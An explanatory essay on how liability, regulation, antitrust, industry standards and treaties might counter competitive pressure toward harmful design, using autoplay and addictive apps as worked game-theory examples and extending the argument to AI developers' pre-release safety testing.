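# Can institutions govern competitive pressure on technology design?

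## What competitive pressure is and which institutions can answer it

Competitive pressure is the loss of users, revenue or position that a firm expects if it holds back while its rivals do not. For example, a video app that does not use autoplay, which starts the next clip automatically, may lose some viewers to rivals that do. This pressure may lead firms to build products that harm people even when none of them wants to. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time, face a similar choice when they decide how long to test a model before release.

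Netflix turns autoplay on by default, so the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer steps in. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly split 76 regular Netflix users in the United States into two equal groups and had one group turn autoplay off. Over 10 to 17 days, that group watched 21 minutes a day less on average, and its sessions were 17 minutes shorter. The study was small and brief and left out light users, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. Participants disagreed on whether autoplay's drawbacks outweigh its convenience. That matters for whether autoplay counts as addictive design, a term for features that make people use a product more than they themselves would choose on reflection.

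### A game with two firms

Suppose two video apps of equal size, A and B, each decide whether to use autoplay. The table gives invented yearly profits, in millions, with A's first.

| | B leaves autoplay out | B uses autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves autoplay out | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| A uses autoplay | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

If firm B leaves autoplay out, firm A earns 14 by using it and 10 by leaving it out. If B uses autoplay, A earns 7 by using it and 4 by leaving it out. A therefore earns more with autoplay whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both use it and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had left it out. This is a collective action problem, because each party does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. A mutual promise would not solve it, because a firm that trusts its rival to keep the promise earns 4 more by breaking its own.

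This result depends heavily on the invented numbers, which are based on the assumption that autoplay mostly moves viewers from one app to the other. If autoplay enlarged the whole market, so that two firms using it earned 12 each, the firms would have no collective action problem and would probably fight any rule against the feature. The table doesn't include harm to users, which could be large in either case.

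A firm gains 4 by using autoplay instead of abstaining if its rival abstains, and 3 if its rival uses it. A fine above 4 that is certain to be imposed therefore makes abstaining the better choice whatever the rival does. With a fine of 3.5, one firm would keep autoplay and pay the fine, and the other would do best to abstain.

Fines are rarely certain, though. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, give the standard calculation, in which a firm that does not mind risk weighs its gain against the expected fine, which is the amount multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the fine in the game must exceed 16 to outweigh the extra 4 the firm earns. Delay raises the figure. If a case takes three years and the firm earns an extra 4 each year, it gains 12 before the penalty, and the fine must exceed 48 at the same odds.

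Polinsky and Shavell base the fine on the harm a firm causes, not on its gain. They set it at *h*/*p*, the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that a firm goes ahead only when it gains more than others lose. If only one firm adopts autoplay, it gains 4 and its competitor loses 6, which leaves the two firms poorer together. A regulator who counted only the harm to users could set the fine too low to prevent this.

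### Who bears the cost

An externality is a harm that a product does to people other than its buyer and seller. If an AI model helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the harm falls on the patients rather than on the AI company or its customer. An internality is a harm that users do to themselves and fail to weigh when they choose. For example, a viewer who meant to sleep at eleven might keep watching until one and lose two hours of sleep.

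*Regulating Internalities*, by the economist Hunt Allcott and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015), makes the second idea precise. In its model, people act when the value they perceive exceeds the price, but the perceived value can differ from the true value by a bias. Suppose watching one more episode means losing sleep worth 3 to the viewer. The episode is truly worth 2 but feels worth 4, so the viewer watches and ends up 1 worse off. A charge of 2, equal to the bias, would deter this viewer. Another viewer, for whom the episode is truly worth 4 but feels worth 6, would pay the charge and rightly keep watching. A ban would stop both, which is why Allcott and Sunstein generally prefer taxes to bans.

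Regulators find internalities harder to prove than externalities because the injured person also made the choice, and the regulator has to show that it was a mistake. For an externality, the regulator has to measure damage to people who never agreed to it. Allcott and Sunstein would trust choices that people make actively, with good information and after thought. Where impulse is a problem, they would trust choices that people make ahead of time. By that test, an evening of default autoplay is weak evidence of what viewers want, but it doesn't follow that they want to watch exactly 21 minutes less.

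The estimated benefits of fuel-economy rules can depend heavily on whether buyers already account for fuel costs. In 2012 the US road safety regulator estimated that its new standards for cars would bring a net $61 billion from reduced externalities and $475 billion in net private gains. The larger sum made sense only if something, such as inattention to fuel costs, had kept buyers from choosing more efficient cars on their own. Economists tested whether used-car prices moved with petrol prices as they would if buyers paid full attention to fuel costs. One study found that buyers took account of 76 percent of future fuel costs, and two others found something close to full attention. Allcott and Sunstein leave open whether the regulator's engineering model or the price studies were wrong.

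The dispute now extends to addictive design. In a consultation quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the European Commission said that addictive features make consumers spend more time and money online "than intended", which describes an internality without using the term. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's impact assessment for the proposed Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. The assessment estimates that the whole package could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time.

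Critics reject the premise. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that a definition based on "excessive" use could cover books and television. Mannix and Dudley (2015), in *Point/Counterpoint*, warned against letting regulators control consumers "for their own good". ITIF's second objection is stronger than its first. An internality does not require an illness, but somebody has to decide how much use is excessive, and on what evidence. In its preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026, the European Commission cited the time that minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). These signs suggest a loss of control, but they cannot show whether users regretted or enjoyed the time they spent.

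Fines also deter less when proof is uncertain. Polinsky and Shavell show that two kinds of error reduce deterrence: clearing the guilty, which lowers the expected fine for a violation, and punishing the innocent, which reduces the advantage of complying. If investigators clear one offender in five and penalise one innocent firm in twenty, the fine in the game must exceed about 21, up from 16.

### Why rules tend to come late

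The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, complains that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from a toy to something that reshapes the economy. Amodei runs one of the competing AI firms and is promoting his company's own bill, but AI does change faster than Congress acts.

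David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is plain, people have built habits, investments and businesses around the technology, and change has become slow and costly. Collingridge gave the example of the car, which its makers could have altered easily in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution. A faster legislature would narrow the pacing problem but still face the Collingridge dilemma, because acting sooner would not help lawmakers know what to forbid.

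History does not support the bleakest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points to forty years of success against pollution and industrial accidents. Control often came late, after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but it caught up. It worked best where the product was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar, as with exhaust gases, which follow known chemistry whatever engine they come from. It worked less well where the risk depended on how people respond to a technology, or where the technology was a broad and loosely defined capability. Addictive apps seem to fit the first case and general-purpose AI the second. The article counts late control as a success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible, a condition that matters a great deal for AI.

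One way around the dilemma is to gather information before writing detailed rules. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 AI's risks were too unclear for such rules, so Anthropic backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough to require outside testing and let the government block a release.

### The institutions and what each does to a firm's incentives

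Product liability makes a firm pay for injuries after they happen. Under strict liability, the firm pays whenever its product causes harm, so the price reflects the expected damage and the firm has a reason to sell less of a dangerous product. Under fault-based liability, it pays only if it behaved badly, so a court must first decide how it should have behaved. Polinsky and Shavell observe that private lawsuits work best when victims know who injured them. A teenager's family knows which app was on the phone, and US plaintiffs brought product liability claims in the social media cases that produced verdicts in 2026. But the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which AI model the attacker used.

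Regulation can penalise a risky act before anyone is hurt. The penalty can then be smaller, because it has to match only the expected harm and not the full damage of a disaster. This is an advantage when the damage would exceed the company's assets, as it might with frontier AI. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so liability gives it no additional reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

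How far a regulation changes the payoffs in the game depends on its details. An off switch that few people find, for example, leaves them almost unchanged. Lawmakers are only now defining what to regulate. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before two Commission proposals in autumn 2026. One of them, the Digital Fairness Act, would require services to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act*. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it feared disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks this leaves too much work to users. The Netflix study supports her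 complaint. Netflix has offered an off switch since 2020, but only in the account settings of its browser version, and 92 percent of the study's participants typically watched on a smart TV.

The proposal would allow the Commission to fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If a company had a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum, its expected fine would be 1.5 percent of turnover, and a feature that earned more than that would still be worth keeping. The chance of a fine depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) argues that the EU's existing platform law, the Digital Services Act, leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear standards, and that companies should have to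 prove their designs are safe.

Industry standards are shared specifications that firms or technical bodies write. They can appear faster than laws and draw on engineers' knowledge. On their own, they impose no fine on firms that ignore them, so in the game each firm would still gain by doing so. Firms have more reason to follow them when large customers or insurers insist on them, or when a court uses them to decide what a careful company would have done.

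Antitrust law can both hinder and help gentler design. It forbids rivals to make agreements that restrict competition, so it may block the simplest way for two rivals to escape the pressure to add autoplay, which is to agree to leave it out. An agreement to withhold a feature that some customers like can resemble a cartel. But antitrust law can also stop a dominant firm from buying or shutting out competitors, which helps users who would switch to a gentler product if one existed.

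A moratorium temporarily takes an option away from everyone, so no firm loses ground to a rival by complying. Researchers have time to learn about harms before the technology becomes entrenched, but everyone forgoes its benefits while the moratorium lasts. Supporters of the September 2026 call to slow AI development want to gain time in this way.

Treaties deal with rivals in different countries. A fine in one country doesn't affect a competitor abroad, and a government that restrains its own companies may fear losing the lead to another state. Governments therefore face the same payoffs as the two apps, but no regulator above them can collect the fine of 4. They have to rely on inspection and on the threat that if one government stops complying, others will too.

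How well institutions can govern competitive pressure depends on facts that people dispute. They disagree about whether rivalry makes products more harmful or users suffer because they have too few rivals to turn to, and about how much of the harm comes from the design. They also disagree about whether regulators and courts act soon enough, and with penalties large enough, to outweigh what a feature earns, or whether the companies end up shaping the rules. If governments or firms agreed to slow a technology down, it is unclear whether the agreement would be lawful, whether competitors abroad would keep to it, and whether anyone would use the time to write better rules.

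## The view that competition pushes designers toward harm

The best-known defence of the view that competition itself makes products harmful is *Phishing for Phools* (2015), by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. They argue that if a firm can profit from a human weakness, some firm will, and firms that refuse will lose out to it. They use "phishing" to mean getting people to do things that benefit the seller but not themselves, and "phool" to mean anyone who falls for it. An excerpt from the book appeared as *Nobel Laureate Economists Say Free Market Competition Rewards Deception and Manipulation*.

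Slot machines began as vending machines for goods such as chewing gum and cigars. Gambling versions appeared around 1893, and by 1899 the *Los Angeles Times* reported up to half a dozen in almost every saloon, with young men playing for hours. Akerlof and Shiller tell this history to show that the same profit motive produced both kinds of machine. Regulators later pushed gambling machines out of most public places, but Nevada still allows them in supermarkets and petrol stations. The average adult there spends 4 percent of income on gambling, nine times the national average. Keen gamblers moving to Nevada may explain some of that gap, but easy access to the machines probably explains part of it.

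Akerlof and Shiller write that managers who decline to exploit customers "tend to be replaced by others with fewer moral qualms", and that even an honest firm will usually have to join in to survive. They don't think that most business people are wicked. One of their examples is Cinnabon, which draws people in with the smell of its frosted pastries. If its founders had not had the idea, somebody else would have had a similar one. "The free-market system exploits our weaknesses automatically," they write, in a passage that Arnold Kling quotes in a review for Econlib.

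The argument rests on two claims, that someone will exploit a weakness and that everyone else must then follow. The second is harder to establish. The book reminded Kling of the junk emails of the mid-1990s that promised sexual enhancement. Enough people presumably bought the products to keep the senders in business, but ordinary pharmacies did not have to send such emails to survive. Cass Sunstein, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, accepts the first claim but says only that honest companies "may well be at a competitive disadvantage" on the second. The pressure to follow is strong only when the exploiter takes customers that the honest firm needs.

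### Why honesty may not win customers

An honest firm that exposes its rivals' tricks can fail to win their customers, as Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson show in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). In their example, a Hilton room costs $100 to supply. Guests who haven't thought about extras such as parking and room service spend $20 on them, and for simplicity the extras cost Hilton nothing. Competition forces Hilton's total revenue down to its costs, so it advertises the room at $80. A rival chain called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras and warns the public about Hilton's prices.

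A guest who heeds the warning can still book at Hilton, bring a mobile phone and take a taxi. If that causes $10 worth of inconvenience, the stay costs $90, which is less than Transparent charges. Transparent has taught Hilton's guests how to get a bargain at Hilton and has gained no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". It can persist even when there are many competitors and advertising is free, because teaching customers makes them less profitable to every firm.

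The result depends on how many guests stay unaware. If only four in ten were unaware, extras would bring in an average of $8 a room and Hilton would have to charge $92. An informed guest would then face a total cost of $102, and Transparent's offer would be better. Gabaix and Laibson give some evidence that ignorance is common. Over a home printer's life, ink cost about ten times as much as the printer, but only 3 percent of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

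A free video app may work in a similar way, with lost sleep as the hidden harm. A viewer who understands the problem can set a timer and keep using the app, while the app earns its money from ads that less careful viewers watch. A rival that charges for a calmer app has little to offer this viewer. The comparison fails for people who understand the problem but cannot stop, since they might pay for an app that stops on its own.

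### Competition for attention

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, applied the argument to video games in 2007, after several players had died during sessions that lasted for days. He suggested that a company that made its game 5 percent more addictive might take half of a competitor's customers. If two games had a million players each, the first company to make the change would have 1.5 million until its rival copied it and the numbers evened out. After ten such rounds, both games would be about 63 percent more addictive, and neither company would have gained a player. The figures are guesses. Some people also avoid games they expect to get hooked on, which would reduce the benefit to a company of making its game more addictive.

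Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, described a similar escalation to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2019 and called it a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". He said companies first added unpredictable rewards, such as new posts when a user pulls down to refresh, and removed stopping points with feeds that never end. They then added follower counts and likes, so that users also wanted attention from one another. Finally, they competed to build the algorithms that best predicted what would keep each person watching. Harris has described autoplay as spreading the same way, with YouTube adopting it first, Netflix copying it after seeing its share of viewers' time shrink, and Facebook following.

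Harris's own career is an example of good intentions achieving little. He joined Google when it bought his company in 2011 and tried to change its products from the inside. He told the senators that he failed because companies lack the right incentive, and that only pressure from governments, shareholders, advertisers and the media had worked. This is one person's experience, and large companies ignore internal critics for many reasons besides competition.

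The philosophers Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez, in *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (2021), trace the incentive to advertising. A cigarette company earns the same amount from a packet whether the customer smokes it or throws it away. Netflix earns the same fee from a subscriber who watches little, and might even save on bandwidth. But a social media company can charge advertisers more the longer its users stay. Bhargava and Velasquez acknowledge that Netflix still uses autoplay. Subscribers who rarely watch may cancel, so subscription companies also have a reason to increase viewing, though probably a weaker one.

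Bhargava and Velasquez call the result exploitative, because people can hardly avoid the internet, and demeaning, because the companies get users to supply the data that helps addict them. They do not claim that companies set out to addict anyone, but they quote Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, as saying that the people behind Facebook and Instagram knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology and "did it anyway."

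A monopoly funded by advertising would also earn more from each extra hour of use, so the advertising argument applies even without competition. Competition adds a penalty for making an app less engaging, because users who leave may spend that time on a competitor's app.

### More rivals, less restraint

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, generalised the argument in the essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Alexander uses the name of Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for any contest in which one competitor gets ahead by giving up something valuable and the others have to do the same. The first competitor then loses the advantage, and all of them are left without the thing they gave up. Alexander writes of such an opportunity, "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out" (quoted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*).

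In Alexander's example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from any one farm costs every farm $1 a month. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700. A farm that switches its filter off earns $999 and leaves the others with $699, so they have a reason to switch theirs off as well. If all of them do, nobody earns anything.

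The outcome depends on the number of owners. If three companies owned about 333 farms each, a company that switched off one filter would save $300 but lose $333 across its own farms, so it would leave the filter on. With four companies of 250 farms each, the loss would be only $250, and the companies would switch their filters off. This is the clearest reason to expect harm to grow with the number of competitors. However, the waste hurts the farms themselves, so their owners would welcome a rule that made everyone use filters. A company whose app keeps people awake may lose nothing by it, and has less reason to want a rule.

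Alexander's critics think the essay underrates decency. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that people could escape many such traps if they were 95 percent selfish instead of completely selfish. If that means valuing a neighbour's dollar at five cents, it would not save the lake. A farm owner would count the harm from switching off the filter as about $51, far less than the $300 saved. The owner would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents to keep it on. If the filter cost $50, five cents would be enough, so slight kindness can prevent harm where restraint is cheap.

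Legal scholars disagree about how competition affects digital products. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (Yi and Li, 2024) reviews 65 studies of manipulative interface design. Some scholars blame increasingly fierce competition for these designs, arguing that firms must exploit users or be replaced. Others blame the power of a few large platforms. The review reports these opinions but does not test them. Economists have studied the question with formal models of addictive platforms.

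The replacement argument also assumes that firms have little profit to spare. A fish farm that earns $699 can survive next to one that earns $999, unless the richer farm uses its money to buy or undercut the other. The largest technology companies could survive losing some viewing time, so they may hold on to it more because of their shareholders' expectations than because of any threat to their survival.

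### The same argument applied to AI

Arkimedz's *Understanding Moloch* (2023) reports that the name Moloch came up repeatedly when the podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed the physicist Max Tegmark about the call to slow AI development. In the AI version of the argument, a developer cuts testing time to release its model first.

Suppose an extra month of safety tests would prevent $200 million of expected damage, of which the developer would bear $30 million through lawsuits and lost trust. Without a rival, most customers would wait, and the delay might cost the developer $5 million, so it would run the tests. If a competitor were about to release a similar model, customers might sign with the competitor instead, and the same delay might cost $50 million. The developer would then skip the tests, although they would save other people $170 million. These figures are invented, but competition could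 make a cautious company careless in this way without changing its values. A court or regulator could get the developer to test again by raising its share of the damage above $50 million.

Having more developers can also raise the chance that at least one releases a dangerous product. A harmful video app mainly hurts the people who use it, so a careful competitor still protects its own users. But a single dangerous AI model could hurt people who have never dealt with its maker, however careful the other companies are. If each developer independently had a one-in-ten chance of releasing such a model, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19 percent with two developers and 65 percent with ten. In practice, developers may influence each other, since one hasty release could push others to hurry, or an accident could make them all more careful.

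### Why many competitive industries sell safe products

Competition does not always reward harm. Restaurants rarely poison people, partly because health inspectors visit them, but also because a customer who falls ill that evening usually knows where dinner came from, stays away and tells others. According to Sunstein, the standard view among economists is that companies that deceive their customers do not last long, and that the law deals with much of the rest. Honesty can be profitable even without inspectors. *Phorced to phish*, a game-theoretic reply to Akerlof and Shiller, finds that an honest trader can have an advantage in some circumstances.

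To explain why some industries are safe and others harmful, the view must add that competition leads to harm only when customers cannot punish the firm, because the harm is delayed, hidden or borne by somebody else. Smokers fall ill decades after they start. The painkiller Vioxx passed the US drug regulator's tests, but Akerlof and Shiller cite an estimate that it caused between 26,000 and 56,000 cardiovascular deaths in five years. No patient could have told from taking the pill that it was dangerous. Pollution harms people who never bought the product.

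Credit ratings went from trustworthy to misleading. Akerlof told the IMF (2015) that after finance became more competitive, agencies that gave honest low ratings lost business. The agencies overrated mortgage securities until the crash of 2008. By Sunstein's account of the book, it also mattered that the securities had become too complex for investors to check and that the banks selling them paid for the ratings. The case therefore supports the broader view that competition does harm when buyers cannot judge quality more than it supports the claim that competition alone is enough.

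Gambling shows that people can also know that something harms them and still be unable to stop. Akerlof and Shiller describe Mollie, a Las Vegas hotel worker who knew that she would lose at the slot machines and kept playing until her money was gone. A competing casino could not have won her over with better information. Some users may be similarly unable to stop using addictive apps, which would explain why people complain about an app and open it again an hour later.

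But people who hold this view can easily see traps where there are none. A writer in the Claremont Review of Books asks whether Cinnabon is a fraud or whether many travellers sincerely enjoy a pastry. Sunstein similarly objects that "phishing" covers too many different things to yield testable predictions, and recommends naming the particular mistake that a firm exploits. Applied to AI, the view does predict something testable, which is that developers will compete hard to remove faults that paying customers notice, such as wrong answers and lost files, and will neglect dangers to everyone else.

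## The view that too little competition is the cause

Other scholars think apps are harmful because their users have too few alternatives. In *Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2020), the economist Fiona Scott Morton and the lawyer David Dinielli argue that Facebook (now Meta) could serve people addictive content because it had so little competition. They had no access to US investigators' files and worked mainly from an interim report by the UK competition authority.

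Facebook's apps have always been free, so a price rise can't be used as evidence of its market power. Scott Morton and Dinielli look at quality instead. A restaurant that serves smaller meals at the same price has in effect raised its price, and a free app that gets worse likewise gives people less for their time and data. Economists call this a rise in the quality-adjusted price. Scott Morton and Dinielli count both addictive content and intrusive data collection as reductions in quality, and they expect most users would agree.

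### Why users stay

A social network is worth more to people when more of their friends use it. If posting on two networks is a nuisance, people gather on the larger one until the smaller ones have little to offer. Scott Morton and Dinielli concluded from the UK evidence that this had already happened. Facebook and Instagram took up 75 percent of the time people spent on social networks, and no rival had captured more than 5 percent of the market in a decade.

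Suppose a user gets 10 points of value a month from her contacts on the dominant app and 5 from its other features. A rival has better features, worth 8, but few of her friends are there, so contacts add only 1. The dominant app is worth 15 to her and the rival 9, so the dominant firm can make its app almost 6 points worse before she leaves. She and her friends would all be better off moving to the rival together, but none gains by moving first, so the users have a collective action problem of their own.

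Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein (2022), in *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement*, argue that market power can make a free app funded by advertising more harmful. The app's owner has no price to raise for users, so it charges advertisers more and makes the app more addictive, which gives it more attention to sell. They are answering the objection that monopoly can be good for public health, since a cigarette monopoly would raise its prices and people would smoke less. Addiction also protects the app owner's position, because people with a strong habit are less likely to try a new competitor. Nie (2025), in *Algorithmic Addiction by Design*, goes further and describes addictive design as a tool that the largest technology companies use to stay dominant.

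### What antitrust remedies would change

Merger control would preserve alternatives. Facebook bought 72 companies between 2005 and 2019, including Instagram and WhatsApp, and US regulators challenged none of the purchases at the time. Rosenquist and colleagues would let regulators block such a deal in a concentrated market if they showed that the company being bought competes on quality, which could include protecting its users' mental health.

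They would also change what counts as a defence. Judges often treat a rise in output as a sign that consumers have gained, so a merger that led people to use an app for longer could look beneficial. Rosenquist and colleagues compare this to counting an addict's extra pills as a benefit of the painkiller OxyContin. They would make the company show that the additional use did people good. Short visits by new users might pass that test, but teenagers' late-night scrolling probably would not.

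Data portability lets people take their data, such as a list of friends, to another service. Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group, notes that Scott Morton and Dinielli accuse Facebook of preventing competitors from transferring these lists. A portable list would save the user in the example from looking up her friends again. But if her friends have not joined the rival, her contacts there are still worth only 1.

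Interoperability does more, because it lets people on different services exchange posts and messages, as they already can by email. The user could join the rival and keep the full 10 points from her contacts, for a total of 18. The dominant firm would then have to improve its app by more than 3 points to keep her. Scott Morton and Dinielli leave remedies to others, but they say that mandatory interoperability might be necessary.

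Structural separation breaks a company into independent businesses. If Meta had to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, its users could switch to new rivals. Nie suggests a different split, separating social media platforms from their owners' other businesses. Meta, for example, promotes its AI chatbot inside Facebook and Instagram, so it can profit from users' attention beyond showing them ads. A separate platform would lose that extra reason to keep people online, although it would still earn more from ads the longer they stayed. Nie also wants the law to make platforms turn attention-seeking features off by default, which suggests that separation alone would not be enough.

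### What happened when a strong rival arrived

TikTok, which entered the US market in 2018, gives some idea of what people choose when they don't have to use the same app as their contacts. Its main feed shows videos that an algorithm picks from strangers' posts, so a new user doesn't need friends on the app. By early 2025, more than 170 million Americans were using it each month.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes how Meta responded by copying TikTok's format under the name Reels, which it added to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. When Meta withheld Reels from some Instagram users as an experiment, those who had it spent almost 50 percent more time on the app. By January 2025, friends' content accounted for only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spent on Instagram.

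Scott Morton and Dinielli were right that a serious rival would force the company to change its product, but the change made the apps more absorbing. It also weakened the lock-in, since people who mostly watch strangers' videos can watch them elsewhere. Contacts may still matter for private messages, which have replaced much public posting.

The opinion decided a case in which the FTC, a US competition regulator, accused Meta of illegally keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. He counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, which left Meta with less than half of the time people spend on these apps, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*. The FTC appealed, and MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency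 was still asking the appeals court to revive the case.

The ruling damages the view less than Meta's win suggests. The FTC had to prove that Meta holds a monopoly now, and Facebook may well have had one when Scott Morton and Dinielli were writing. The FTC also based its claim of falling quality on a growing number of ads, worsening opinions of the company and neglect of friends' posts, not on addiction. Boasberg rejected all three arguments, and he treated the extra time people spent on Reels as evidence that Meta was "giving its customers what they want". Rosenquist and colleagues had warned against this inference three years earlier, because people can spend more time on something they would prefer to give up. Boasberg left open whether more competition would make Meta's apps better.

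### Would a gentler app win?

Antitrust remedies make it easier for people to leave an app, but they do not help them judge which app to use instead. Suppose the user in the example can now reach her friends from any app. One app adds an endless feed that feels worth 3 more points to her but leaves her 2 points worse off because she loses sleep. She will choose it over an otherwise identical app, and interoperability will have made that mistake easier. If she could see how the feed would affect her overall, she would use the same freedom to choose the app without it.

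Rosenquist and colleagues concede that users cannot see or measure the true quality of a platform, so firms compete on how good the content seems. For example, when Facebook was still competing with MySpace and other networks, it attracted people by promising not to harvest their personal data, then quietly began to collect it. Scott Morton and Dinielli argue that this deception helped Facebook gain its monopoly, because it happened while the company was growing fast and still had rivals. They add that a rival that did protect privacy could not make the difference clear to users. When users can't check firms' claims, competition may lead firms to make better promises without improving their products.

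Some users do notice the harm. Rosenquist and colleagues cite internal company research in which many teenagers said they found Instagram addictive. The view is most convincing for people like these, who might leave if they could reach their friends elsewhere. Others may stay but limit their use, like the informed hotel guests in Gabaix and Laibson's model.

A gentler entrant also has to make money. If a typical app keeps each user for 60 minutes a day and the gentler one for 40, and both earn the same from ads per minute, the gentler app needs 50 percent more users to match its rival's revenue. It could charge a subscription instead, but Rosenquist and colleagues point out that it would seem to be charging for something other apps offer for free.

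Meta offers Europeans ad-free versions of its apps for €5.99 a month on the web or €7.99 on a phone. Fewer than one user in 10,000 has accepted, according to evidence from a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The ad-free versions keep the endless feed, so the low uptake is weak evidence of what people would pay for a calmer app.

Rosenquist and colleagues still expect some firms to compete on safety. Volvo built its reputation on safe cars, and the Disney Channel attracts parents with wholesome programmes. Parents are a promising market for gentler apps because they choose for their children, are not hooked themselves, and may notice when a child is using the phone late at night. TikTok introduced a tool for limiting screen time in 2019 and added parental controls in 2020, which Rosenquist and colleagues take as a sign that this competition has begun.

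These tools are weak evidence, because a company can add them cheaply and keep the feed that holds people's attention. The European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok's addictive design came six years after the parental controls. Rosenquist and colleagues acknowledge that Facebook and Instagram may have taken similar steps in response to political pressure as much as to competition. They also accept that more rivals could start a race to the bottom, though they think it much more likely that at least one firm would choose safety. Economists have used models of platform rivalry to examine when that would happen.

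### The race to the top in AI

Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies can use competition to raise one another's standards. In what Amodei calls a race to the top, one company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it is workable, and its rivals then find that they are losing out by not doing the same. Amodei says the term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

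Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people who join Anthropic say they chose it because of a particular practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that once a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This mechanism avoids part of the problem with addictive apps, because the people judging quality are experts. An AI researcher can read a company's safety reports and question its staff before accepting a job, while most customers would not know what to ask. The researcher can also leave a company more easily than a user can leave a network that all their friends are on. And because each company chooses on its own to copy the practice, the companies don't need an agreement that antitrust law might forbid.

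How much recruitment can change a developer's behavior depends on what the safety practice costs. Suppose a developer loses ten candidates a year because it does not publish its safety tests, and each loss costs it $2 million, or $20 million in total. It would gain by publishing the tests if that cost $5 million. But losing the same ten candidates would not justify an extra month of testing if, as in the earlier example, the delay would cost $50 million because a competitor was about to release a similar model. Recruitment can therefore spread cheap safeguards without slowing any developer down. Candidates may also value high pay or fast progress more than caution, and a company can copy the practices they ask about while neglecting work that outsiders never see.

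The evidence for the recruitment effect is Amodei's own account, which names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them. A company can also become "much more interested" in a practice without adopting it. The essay describes one practice that may be spreading, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps to the whole industry. If other companies follow, the government may have influenced them as much as job candidates did.

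Amodei does not claim that the race to the top is enough. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and asks for legislation, including speed limits on AI development. He also writes that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads them, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's example led every developer to test more thoroughly, but its models pushed them all to release six months sooner, the better tests might not make up for the lost time.

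Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy despite many mistakes. This is hard to check because nobody knows how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic. He adds in a footnote to the essay that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. A developer worried about speeding up the field could therefore set its example from second place, if it accepted less influence and probably less revenue.

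## Two views of regulation: it redirects competition, or it fails too

Amodei's request for legislation relies on an older idea, that a rule binding every company can change what the companies compete on. In the autoplay game, a law banning autoplay would leave each firm with 10 instead of 7, and neither would lose viewers to the other by complying. They would still compete, but they would have to win viewers with better programmes or lower prices.

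A common minimum standard, or floor, could do the same for AI testing. If every developer had to run the extra month of tests from the earlier example, the delay would cost each one closer to $5 million than $50 million, because no rival could get ahead by skipping the tests. That is less than the $30 million of damage each would otherwise bear, so they would have little reason to resist. Amodei would model regulation on the US aviation regulator, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Outside experts would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

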